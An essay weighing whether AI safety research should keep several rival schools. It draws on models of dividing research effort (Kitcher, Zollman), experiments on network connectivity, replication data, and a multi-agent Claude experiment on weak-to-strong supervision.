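The gaps may mean that too few people work on these problems, but Zarncke gave other possible explanations. Some problems may no longer need solving, researchers may be working on them under other names, or he may have made mistakes in the table. His own project seemed to cover every column, which he attributed to knowing how his own work related to each problem. Other researchers might fill in many of the blanks in their own rows. Zarncke used language models to help make the table and revised it in August 2026 after criticism, so it is more useful as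 a list of places to check than as a measure of neglect.

The objection also overlooks people whom a new school might bring into the field. Zarncke had followed AI safety since LessWrong's early days, but he credits Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, with the first agenda he could contribute to. That agenda led him to found a research project in 2022. Arb Research found only a handful of people working on Byrnes's agenda. Moving all of them to iterative alignment would increase its staff by no more than 1% and leave nobody on the smaller agenda. Some of them might also be much less useful on iterative alignment, or leave the field.

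Having too few researchers in each school is a serious problem for work that needs large experiments or several kinds of expertise. The best reply is that concentrating effort helps only if researchers know where to concentrate it, and they do not agree on that.

### Hearing mostly one side

A commenter under Soares's post worried that LessWrong's users could assess every argument they saw fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because they had seen a biased selection. In the commenter's invented example, there are 50 pieces of evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe and 500 that it will not. If users have found 25 of the pieces for catastrophe but only five of those against, the evidence they have seen is five to one in favour, while the full evidence is ten to one against.

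The commenter's evidence was that LessWrong has far more arguments that alignment will be hard than that it will be easy. Another user replied that this could be because most of the good arguments are on that side, just as it is easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat, which nobody takes as a sign of bias. The commenter thought the comparison was unfair, since a round Earth has massive empirical support and the case for an AI catastrophe relied much more on theory. The number of arguments on each side cannot show whether the search for them was biased, because an honest search and a biased one could produce the same count.

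The commenter also thought it significant that many machine learning researchers did not see AGI as a threat to human survival. A third participant answered that once someone has examined their opponents' arguments and found them weak, they learn little more from the disagreement itself. This participant accepted that the method works only if the person's own reasoning is sound, and that outsiders may reasonably remain less certain. The reply is sensible, but it holds only if the opponents' best arguments have reached the group, which the commenter doubted. The commenter came to see why people who had studied a question closely might be more confident about it, but still urged them to be careful.

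A critic in O'Gara's thread made a similar complaint about the opposite camp. The critic felt that Epoch's culture showed more disgust at the idea of AGI coming soon than curiosity about the arguments for it, and feared that Epoch's mistakes were leading it to act in ways that would harm the future. A member of the team replied that they had personally moved towards earlier dates a few years before, and asked for examples. The critic said the impression came from one conversation some years earlier and might not apply to Epoch in other settings. Outsiders can therefore misjudge how closed a group is, because they also see only a small and possibly unusual sample.

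The best reply to this objection is that more schools can help correct the bias. Groups with different assumptions look for different evidence, so together they should find more of it, but this corrects the bias only if they read one another's findings.

### The risk of agreeing too soon

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, saw the appeal of a single paradigm. When he read a new post on the Alignment Forum, he often had to look at the author's name to guess how it fitted into the field. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, readers can recognise the type of result and know why it matters, whoever wrote it.

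Shimi nevertheless thought alignment researchers would be making a mistake if they adopted one paradigm now. They could build the field around a single concept, such as agency, and hope that understanding it would make the solution obvious. But researchers in other sciences have taken decades or centuries to get from a first paradigm to one that could handle the questions people later thought fundamental, and advanced AI might arrive sooner. Or they could agree now on definitions of "AI" and "well-behaved" and make everyone work within them. That would give them a well-defined problem, but any mistake in the definitions would affect all their work.

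Inner and outer alignment show how this could happen. Shimi noted that inner alignment only really makes sense if developers build AI by training a model step by step. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* challenges another assumption, that a safe AI must aim precisely at a score that captures what people want. On this view, developers can use scores to shape a system without making the score its goal, and an exact match might be harder than alignment itself. If that is right, a field that had adopted this version of the two problems as its paradigm would have set itself an unnecessary and possibly impossible task. Even researchers who disagree with this criticism benefit from working in a field where others can raise it.

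Shimi proposed that researchers keep several paradigms but make their assumptions explicit. Before offering a solution, they would explain which AI systems their work concerned and what they counted as good behaviour. Some readers were not sure that anyone wanted a single paradigm so soon, and Shimi admitted that he had heard the idea only in private conversations. One reader asked what researchers should do differently. Another worried that long statements of assumptions would make posts harder to read. A short statement would avoid most of that problem and would help with the confusion over terms.

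### Fewer schools or better communication?

Thin staffing depends more directly on the number of schools than the other three problems do. Even so, closing a school reduces this problem only if its members move to work they can do well.

More schools also make it harder to keep track of terms. The Alignment Forum contributor had to compare six pairs to cover four approaches, and eight approaches would make 28 pairs. But if each school explained its terms in ordinary language, eight schools would need only eight explanations. Most of the confusion therefore comes from poor communication, although more schools make it worse.

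Poor communication also explains part of the engineers' reluctance, because they cannot easily see what the schools disagree about or what would change anyone's mind. The schools also make few distinctive predictions, but that is a separate problem that a single school could have too. Groups select evidence in a biased way when they do not hear one another's best arguments. Merging the schools could make this bias worse, because fewer people would look for evidence that the remaining school had missed.

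## What do mathematical models say about dividing researchers among approaches?

People who agree that AI safety should keep several approaches may still disagree about how many researchers each should get. Victoria Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, treated the question much as an investor would. Because nobody knows how advanced AI will be designed, she wanted different teams to work under different assumptions. Some of their work would prove useless, but at least one team would be more likely to be right.

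Krakovna sorted the assumptions along several dimensions. One was how closely future AI will resemble today's, which tends to divide prosaic researchers from those at MIRI. Others were whether developers should write down what they want or have the system learn it from data, and whether they should build a single unified agent or many separately trained parts that can check one another. She then looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were working on, such as AI made of many parts. She defended MIRI's controversial research in the same way, arguing that no other group shared its combination of assumptions, so it covered a possibility that everyone else had neglected.

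In a talk the same year, *What does and doesn't AI mean for effective altruism*, Cotton-Barratt (2017) argued for spreading resources across different scenarios for how AI might develop. Neither argument shows how much each option should get. For example, a field with 500 people on one approach and five on another already has a portfolio, but that could still be a bad way to divide them.

### How many people should work on the less likely approach?

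The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists who wanted to find the structure of an important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs, or they could guess and build toy models. Everyone agreed that X-rays gave a chemist the better chance, so they all used X-rays. Each chemist's choice was sensible, but the group never found the structure, because only the models could have revealed it and nobody had built any.

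A small example shows how much a group can lose like this. Suppose exactly one of two approaches can solve a problem. Approach A is the right one with probability 0.7, and approach B with probability 0.3. Each of ten researchers has a 0.2 chance of solving the problem if they work on the right approach, independently of the others.

If n people work on the right approach, the chance that they all fail is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. With n people on A and the rest on B, the group's chance of success is therefore:

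0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.666 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.691 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.672 |

The best split is seven researchers on A and three on B, even though all ten think A is more likely to be right, because each extra person on A adds less than the one before. The tenth person on A makes a difference only if A is right and the other nine have failed, so they add about 0.019 to the chance of success, compared with 0.06 for the first person on B.

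Kitcher's general formula gives about 6.9 as the best number of researchers on A, which agrees with the table. With these numbers, at least one researcher should work on B unless A's probability is above about 0.88. Larger groups should divide more evenly, and 100 researchers should split 52 to 48. The best split doesn't depend on one of the approaches working. If there were a 50% chance that both would fail, every figure in the last column would halve and the same split would still be best.

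But the example assumes that small teams can achieve something. Suppose instead that an approach has no chance of success with fewer than eight people, and the same chance as before with eight or more. With seven on A and three on B, the chance of success is now 0. Putting all ten on A still gives 0.625, and no split does better.

Kitcher considered a less abrupt version of this, in which returns rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off once the approach has all the people it can use. If eight people are enough to reach that level, the best split on his curve is again seven and three, which gives a 0.765 chance of success, compared with 0.7 if all ten work on A. So the case for staffing a minority approach depends on whether three people would achieve a little or nothing. In AI safety, a team of three is most likely to achieve nothing when the work needs large experiments.

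Time matters as well. Kitcher also modelled a community that has to choose between two theories, each of which currently faces problems. If there are enough people to give both theories a proper trial, dividing the community is better when:

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems. Putting everyone on the true theory has a value of u₁, and putting everyone on the false one has a value of −u₁. Dividing researchers and then settling the question has a smaller value than u₁, called u₂. If q₁ is 0.7, q₂ is 0.3 and u₂ is half of u₁, dividing is better than concentrating only when p is above 0.8. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may put a high value on concentrating effort now, so the case for dividing researchers is weaker on short timelines.

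### Who will choose the unpopular approach?

In the ten-person example, three people have to work on an approach they think will probably fail. A central planner could assign them to it. AI safety has no central planner, but large funders have some of the same power. Krakovna wanted grantmakers to keep encouraging people with different backgrounds to enter the field, and mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that were good enough.

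Kitcher suggested that ambition might also lead researchers to spread out across approaches. Suppose that whoever finds the molecule's structure wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to be that person. An approach becomes less attractive as more people join it, because each of them has a smaller chance of winning. Kitcher showed that selfish researchers will sometimes divide themselves almost as well as a wise ruler would divide them.

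They wouldn't do so in the example above. With all ten on A, each has a 0.0625 chance of winning the prize. Someone who moved to B alone would have a 0.06 chance, so nobody would move. The prize works better if the problem is easier. If each person on the right approach had a 0.5 chance of solving it, seven selfish researchers would end up on A and three on B. This would give the group a 0.957 chance of success, close to the best possible 0.970 and far above the 0.699 they would get by all working on A.

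When one person can't achieve enough alone, Kitcher proposes that several move together, as when the head of a laboratory changes approach and takes the students along. A new scene in AI safety could do something similar by giving people colleagues and jobs on an approach that few would have joined alone. Members who believe in the approach don't need a prize to work on it either. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no available force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought this was better for geology than everyone giving up.

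This is the best support his model gives for separate schools, but it is indirect, because all ten researchers in the example share the same beliefs and differ only in what they work on. If funders can persuade researchers to work on approaches they think are unlikely to succeed, a single school with several agendas would do just as well. Separate schools are more useful if most researchers will only work on what they believe in.

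The researchers in Kitcher's model also have to know how likely each approach is to succeed with a given number of people, and the selfish ones have to know where everyone else is working. Kitcher admitted that this was an idealisation. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argued that modellers should show either that such a simplification is roughly true or that the result doesn't depend on it. Arb Research's survey gives rough numbers for how many people work on each AI safety agenda, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much another ten people would add.

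### Can researchers share results too quickly?

Kitcher's model leaves out how researchers learn from one another's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), adapting work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In his model, researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They learn about the new method only if somebody uses it.

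In Zollman's introductory example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. Both happen to get slightly disappointing results, which have a probability of 0.6 if the new treatment is worse and 0.4 if it is better.

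If all four hear both results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below 0.5, so everyone uses the old treatment and nobody collects more evidence on the new one, which makes the mistake permanent. The chance of this is 16%. But if the most optimistic researcher had not heard the other result, their estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56. They would have tried the new treatment again and might have found out that it was better.

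Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in much the same way. Early in the twentieth century, researchers had evidence for two causes, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist, Palmer, reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory, so few were looking for evidence that could have corrected him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that these bacteria were the main cause of ulcers.

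Zollman ran computer simulations to find out whether his example was a fluke. He gave the researchers random starting beliefs and arranged them in three kinds of network. In a cycle, each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle plus a central researcher who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everything. In each round, the researchers used the method they preferred, looked at their own and their neighbours' results, and updated their beliefs. A run ended when everyone had chosen the old method, or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better.

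Over 10,000 runs for each group size, groups connected in a cycle found the better method most often, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle. Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six people. On his chart for groups of six, success rates range from about 80% to 90%, and average times from about 200 to 1,400 rounds. Raising the success rate by a few percentage points could therefore take several times as long.

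To see why, he compared the complete network of six with the most reliable one, which was sparse. After disappointing results for the new method, about four times as many people changed their minds in the complete network as in the sparse one. When only one person was still using the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in the complete network. In the sparse network, unlucky results influenced only the people nearby, and someone usually kept testing the new method long enough to correct the error.

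All of Zollman's sparse networks are connected, so good evidence eventually reaches everyone. His results are therefore not an argument for schools that ignore one another. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two. One half could then have stayed wrong however much evidence the other half collected.

In 2010 Zollman published a version in which researchers could be more or less stubborn. Stubborn researchers did well in complete networks, where everyone sees everyone else's results, because they kept testing different methods until there was plenty of evidence. When researchers were both very stubborn and poorly connected, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. The benefit came from what Zollman called transient diversity, disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. *Maintaining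 Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work like this, including sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their habits.

### How hard does the problem have to be?

In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with other numbers. For groups of ten in which each person made 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5% and above. At those rates, the difference between the methods was so clear that even well-connected groups almost always settled on the better one.

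Larger groups also had less to gain from sparse communication. With Zollman's original success rates, 100 researchers found the better method in 99.12% of runs in the complete network and 100% in the cycle. But they took 1,977 rounds on average in the cycle, compared with 20 in the complete network. Few fields would accept a delay that long to avoid an error rate below 1%.

The cycle did have a clear advantage when the group was small, when researchers collected little data at a time, or when the two methods were almost equally good. In these cases, evidence arrives slowly and a run of bad luck can mislead everyone. Some of AI safety resembles this, because many agendas have only a handful of researchers and may produce only a few informative results a year. But nobody has measured how close the rival methods are, so the claim that sparse networks would help the field is a guess.

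Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues thought cutting communication was a poor solution, since it gives researchers less information just when information is hardest to get. They preferred stubborn researchers who keep investigating an unpopular theory, or higher standards of evidence for accepting or rejecting one. They also tested a model in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. Sparse networks did better when this was rare (5% of the time) and complete networks did better when it was common (35%). Both effects faded as the better option became easier to identify. Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex", but thinks a few general lessons are possible.

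For AI safety, this work supports having schools whose members persist with their own approach while reading everyone else's results. It gives much weaker support for isolating schools from one another.

### Searching a landscape of approaches

Scientists usually have more than two options, and they often don't know what all of them are. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon modeled this by representing a research topic as a landscape. Each point is an approach, and its height is the value of what scientists can learn from that approach. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg's description of the project, the scientists don't know the landscape's shape at first and learn it by exploring.

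Weisberg and Muldoon modeled three kinds of scientists. One kind ignored what others had done, "followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided those approaches. Groups of followers did worse than scientists who ignored others' work, and groups of mavericks did much better than either. In mixed groups, the mavericks also made the followers more productive. If this held for AI safety, founders of new schools would help even the people who never joined those schools.

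In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had reached their conclusions about dividing labour because of errors. They also extended the model to more complex landscapes and concluded that people should be sceptical about the benefits of learning from others there. Given this critique, Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 model alone is weak evidence that a field needs mavericks.

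In later landscape models, diversity helped under narrower conditions. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, varied how scientists learned and found that diversity helped only when the problem was difficult enough. Wu reported in *Better than Best* that a group can do better if each member copies a randomly chosen solution that beats their own, rather than always copying the best one available. This keeps several approaches going for a while, as stubbornness does in Zollman's model, whereas people who all copy the best solution soon end up doing the same thing.

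### What if schools judge success differently?

In all these models, researchers with the same evidence agree about which approach is best. AI safety researchers often don't. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) changes the landscape model to allow for such disagreement. In its main simulations, an approach consists of ten either-or choices, and the value of each choice depends on five of the others. Thirty researchers start in random places. In each step, a researcher tries changing one choice and keeps the change if it looks like an improvement. The researcher then looks at what their contacts are doing and switches if another approach looks better.

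When everyone used the same standards, the simulation reproduced Zollman's result that well-connected groups improve quickly but often get stuck on a mediocre approach, while sparsely connected groups do better in the end. When people had different standards, groups did best if everyone was connected and shared everything they tried, including what they had rejected.

This happens because one researcher may try and reject an approach that another would have valued highly. If people only report their favourites, the second researcher never hears about it. A sparse network has the same problem, since a go-between who sees no value in an idea doesn't adopt it and so never passes it on. In a group with shared standards, the go-between would adopt any good idea, and it would eventually reach everyone.

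Under full sharing, mixed groups did better than the best groups with shared standards once people disagreed about roughly 30% of the elements they were judging. The advantage depended on how many assessments of each disputed element were possible. The mixed group did better when there could be up to ten, but the group with shared standards still did better when there were only two.

The practical advice for AI safety is to publish failures and abandoned work where other schools will see them. Google DeepMind's report on its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders is an example. A school that sees those tools as a step towards something else may learn more from the report than one that was about to give them up.

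But the model doesn't show that disagreement about standards makes AI safer. Michelini and Osorio mainly measured success by how satisfied each researcher was with their own approach. This suits their example of photosynthesis, where Justus von Liebig wanted to improve crops, Adolf Baeyer wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde, and both could succeed. Two safety researchers who are satisfied with different methods for controlling the same AI, however, may both be wrong. The model also leaves out the effort of understanding people with different standards. The confusion over inner and outer alignment suggests this effort can be great.

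### Can researchers read the results?

The models depend most on the assumption that researchers can tell how well an approach has done. Kitcher assumed that any answer to the chemists' problem would be "recognizably either correct or incorrect". The researchers in Zollman's model count successes, and scientists exploring a landscape learn the height of the point they have reached.

A second school helps the field only if outsiders can recognise its successes, as the worked example shows. Suppose the three people on B can recognise a correct solution but can't convince anyone else, so the field follows A whatever they report. Their work then adds nothing to the field's chance of adopting a solution that works. With seven people on A, that chance is 0.7 × 0.790, or 0.553, which is lower than the 0.625 from putting all ten on A.

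Some AI safety research produces scores that most schools can interpret. Researchers can measure how often a model behaves badly before and after a change in training, or how often a safeguard stops a model that another team has set up to evade it. They have no such score for whether a method will still work on an AI far more capable than any they can test. A good result on today's models is evidence about this only if future systems are similar enough. That similarity was the first assumption in Krakovna's portfolio, and it is one of the schools' main disagreements.

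| Model | What it assumes | Does AI safety meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Kitcher: dividing people between two approaches | Everyone can recognise a correct answer | Sometimes for work on current models; not for claims about much more capable AI |
| | Researchers know each approach's chances and what extra people would add | No; the schools disagree about the chances, and estimates of what more people would add are guesses |
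| Zollman: learning from neighbours' results | Every trial gives a result that all researchers interpret in the same way | Partly; they can agree on a test score and disagree about what it means for future AI |
| | One option is already well understood | No; even the most common methods are unproven for advanced AI |
| Rosenstock and colleagues: when sparse networks help | Few researchers, little data or nearly equal options | Plausibly in small agendas; less so in large experimental ones |
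| *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*: searching for valuable approaches | Each approach has a fixed value that scientists learn when they try it | Rarely; an approach's value may depend on what kind of AI developers build later |
| Michelini and Osorio: researchers with different standards | Each researcher succeeds by meeting their own standards | No; a method can satisfy its designers and still fail |
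| | Researchers can understand and assess one another's work without extra effort | No; even specialists use basic terms differently |

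## What have experiments and research records shown?

In Zollman's simulations, small groups working on a hard problem did better when results spread slowly. Researchers have made similar comparisons with real people, and well-connected groups did better in some experiments and worse in others.

### Groups that shared everything and groups that did not

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a medicine for a virtual virus. Each player started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time, which allowed 56 mixtures. Every mixture earned a score. One also unlocked a new ingredient called A1, and another unlocked B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, while B1 led to B2 and then B3. Scores rose with each step, but to get past the third ingredient on either path, a player had to mix A3 with B3.

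The students played in groups of six, with 12 groups in each condition. After each of the 72 trials, everyone in a fully connected group saw what the other five had made. Each partly connected group was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's mixtures. After that, individual players took turns visiting another pair for three trials at a time.

Six of the fully connected groups found A3 and four found B3, but none found both. Of the partly connected groups, 11 found A3, eight found B3, and seven found both and then combined them. The fully connected groups scored higher than the partly connected groups early in the game but lower by the end.

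The fully connected groups did worse because their members copied each other's successes. When someone found a useful new ingredient, players who could see it adopted it within two trials in almost 70% of cases. Soon the whole group was on one path, and starting again on the other would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. On average, these groups made their best medicine after only 35 trials.

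Separation didn't always help. In some of the partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path. In two groups, the pairs started on different paths, but visitors showed the weaker pairs a better-scoring path before those pairs had finished their own. Everyone switched to it, and the group got stuck just as a fully connected group would have.

Derex and Boyd designed the game to require both paths, so it was bound to reward variety. They tested whether players would lose that variety by copying one another, and the players did. The game also made learning unusually easy, since a player could look up exactly how someone else had made an ingredient. In real life, small isolated groups can forget skills or fail to pass them on, so Derex and Boyd expect some intermediate amount of contact to work best there.

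Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people had 15 rounds to search a desert map for hidden oil. The map had features that theorists expected to favour slow communication, including mediocre spots where a group could settle too early. As expected, groups that shared information did better than people exploring alone, but the groups whose networks spread information fastest did best.

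### Why the results differ

Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to how players could move in each game. Someone stuck at a mediocre spot on the desert map could try any other spot in the next round. In the medicine game, a player with A3 had to find B1 and B2 before reaching B3. A group that had settled too early could therefore recover with one lucky move in the desert game, but needed several unrewarding moves in the medicine game.

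Research often resembles the medicine game in this respect. Safeguarded AI researchers, for instance, need a world model and a safety specification before they can test any guarantee, so they can't quickly check whether the finished method would work better than their current one. But Derex and Boyd also designed their game so that the two paths would combine into something better. Nobody knows whether that is true of approaches such as Safeguarded AI and control.

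The way people copy matters too. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups of 100 agents in a landscape model much like Michelini and Osorio's, where agents copy a better solution or improve their own by changing one choice at a time. They varied which solution an agent considered copying.

When agents considered the best solution they saw, poorly connected groups did better. A good solution spread so fast in a well-connected group that everyone soon had the same one, and no single change could improve it. But well-connected groups did better when agents considered the most common solution they saw. This kind of copying was slower, so the group kept exploring, and the extra connections helped rare but better solutions spread.

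Barkoczi and Galesic found the same reversal on a map like the one Mason and Watts had used, so the type of map cannot be the whole explanation. They suggested that Mason and Watts's players had tended to copy popular solutions, but they could not be sure what rule the players had followed.

A later experiment used work closer to real research. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people trained in statistics to build models that predicted things such as a large company's weekly sales. In that task, participants chose which of 14 variables to include, which gave 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, they could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's whole model.

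Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials, each with a new problem and two groups that started from the same set of models. In one group everyone was connected to everyone else, and in the other each person saw the work of only four neighbours. To keep the amount of information equal, they showed members of the first group only that group's four best models.

After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the less connected groups. By the end, the less connected group had found a better model in all eight trials. Its best model was 20% better on average, and in four trials it was the best one possible, which no fully connected group found. People in both kinds of group spent the same share of their rounds exploring, but those in the less connected groups explored from more varied starting points, because one decent model had not yet replaced all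 the others.

The software strongly encouraged participants to copy the best performers. It displayed a leaderboard, and if a change made someone's model worse, it restored the old one. Participants therefore couldn't put up with worse results for even one round, whereas a researcher who believes in an approach can do so for a year. This makes the experiment a good guide for fields where everyone has to show steady improvement on a shared score, but a weaker one for fields where researchers can persist with an unpromising approach.

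| Experiment | Participants | How they could search | Which groups did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derex and Boyd | 144 students in groups of six | One step at a time along two paths, which they later had to combine | Partly connected |
| Mason and Watts | 256 experiments with groups of 16 | By trying any point on a map | Better connected |
| Brackbill and Centola | 180 data scientists in groups of 10 or 20 | By changing one variable or copying a whole model | Less connected |

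In all three experiments, people learned from one another mainly by copying finished solutions. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates networks in which two people can also combine their perspectives to find something neither would have found alone. Slow networks still did better when most people copied, but well-connected ones did better when most collaborated. Well-connected groups could also get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

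AI safety researchers both copy and collaborate. A team copies when it adopts a training method because it tops a benchmark, while two people collaborate when they combine a control protocol with a tool for reading a model's internal activity. The case for keeping schools apart is stronger if most contact between them would be copying, but nobody has measured whether it would be.

### Are findings from independent teams more reliable?

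Laboratory games show how groups find solutions, but not whether groups publish claims that turn out to be true. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, studied this in biomedicine with 51,292 claims, taken from 3,363 articles, that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. They compared these claims with the results of a large project in which robots had tested thousands of substances on human cells.

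By chance, a claim would match the robots' results about half the time. Danchev and colleagues focused on effects that the robots had found consistently under different conditions. Among claims about these effects, those with little support, usually from a single paper, matched 19% more often than chance, and those with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, matched 45.5% more often. But 89% of all the claims had support from only one paper.

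A second paper on a claim added less evidence if it shared an author with the first. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time when they shared an author, compared with 88.9% when they had no authors in common. Some of the extra agreement may have come from the same people using the same methods and making the same mistakes.

Danchev and colleagues then looked at 2,493 claims supported by several papers. They measured how much the papers' authors and methods overlapped, and whether a few people had written most of the papers. Claims from centralised communities, meaning those that relied on similar methods and on authors who contributed to many of the papers, were less likely to match the robots' results.

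The estimated effects of independence were large but imprecise. Going from the least to the most independent set of authors in the data multiplied the odds of a match by about 6.3, with a range of about 4 to 10. The figure for methods was almost the same, with a range of about 3 to 12. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 6.3 would raise a 50% chance of a match to about 86%.

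Independence may not have caused all of this, because independent teams may choose to study effects that are already easier to see. There is some sign of this in the results. The first paper on a claim matched the robots' results 72% of the time if the claim eventually gained strong support, compared with 60% if no other paper ever reported it. The robots also worked with cells in a laboratory, so a mismatch does not prove that a published finding was wrong in its original setting.

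For AI safety, this evidence favours having independent teams check the same claim with different methods. It supports having many schools only if they ask some of the same questions. Suppose one group reports that a training method stops a model from deceiving its users. A second group that expects the method to fail, and has its own way of detecting deception, could valuably check that result. A school that studies labour conditions in the AI industry might do useful research, but it would not provide that check.

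### What happens to a subfield when its star dies?

A leading scientist can also affect who enters a subfield. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had lived.

After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of a subfield while the leader was alive. They were also less likely to enter the subfield if the star's former collaborators remained a close-knit group or had influence over journals and funding.

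This fits O'Gara's worry that people defer too much to a few prominent thinkers. It also shows a drawback of strong schools, because a group that protects its members from outside pressure can discourage newcomers from working on the same subject. A field might therefore have many schools but little competition within each topic.

The main limitation is that citations measure influence, and the newcomers' ideas could have been popular without being more accurate. A star's death also ends their own research and disrupts that of close colleagues, so it doesn't show what would happen if a living leader had less influence. AI safety is also much younger than the life sciences, and its newcomers may find it easier to publish without the approval of established researchers because much of the debate takes place on open forums.

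### Sending AI agents in different directions

The most direct test in alignment research used AI agents as the researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. This is a small-scale stand-in for scalable oversight, with the weak model in place of human supervisors. The weak teacher was a language model with about half a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and the strong student had about four billion. In the main task, the student had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better from the teacher's unreliable judgements instead of the correct answers.

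Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student's best accuracy is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches its best accuracy.

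Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Each agent was then given a different, deliberately vague starting direction. For example, one direction was to try interpretability tools, and another was to consider giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents then chose their own ideas and experiments. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97.

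A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions. They soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

To measure how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of 11 families of methods. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas, which is a measure of how evenly the agents were spread across the families:

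H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of active agents working in family i. With nine agents, the entropy is 0 if all are in the same family, about 1.6 if they are spread evenly over three families, and about 3.2 if each is in a different family. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with assigned directions stayed more varied.

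This is good evidence that different starting points can help, but not that isolation does, because the agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. In smaller tests during development, Wen and colleagues also compared ways of sharing findings. The best was to copy everything into each agent's own workspace, where the agent could come across useful results it would not have known to search for.

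The directions also had to be loose. In another development test, Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with it. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and others sounded sensible but failed in practice. Agents committed to a failing idea kept working on it when they would otherwise have switched to something else. A fixed workflow also hurt, because it pushed agents into full experiments before quickly checking the basic assumption. The equivalent for a human school would be to share a starting assumption but let members drop projects that aren't working.

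There are reasons not to read too much into the gap between the two teams. Each condition had only one team of nine, so luck may account for some of it. The directions may also have helped because they contained good advice, not just because they differed from one another. A team whose nine agents all received the same good direction would have helped separate these explanations. The agents were also copies of one model, so they were probably more likely to have the same idea than nine people with different training would be.

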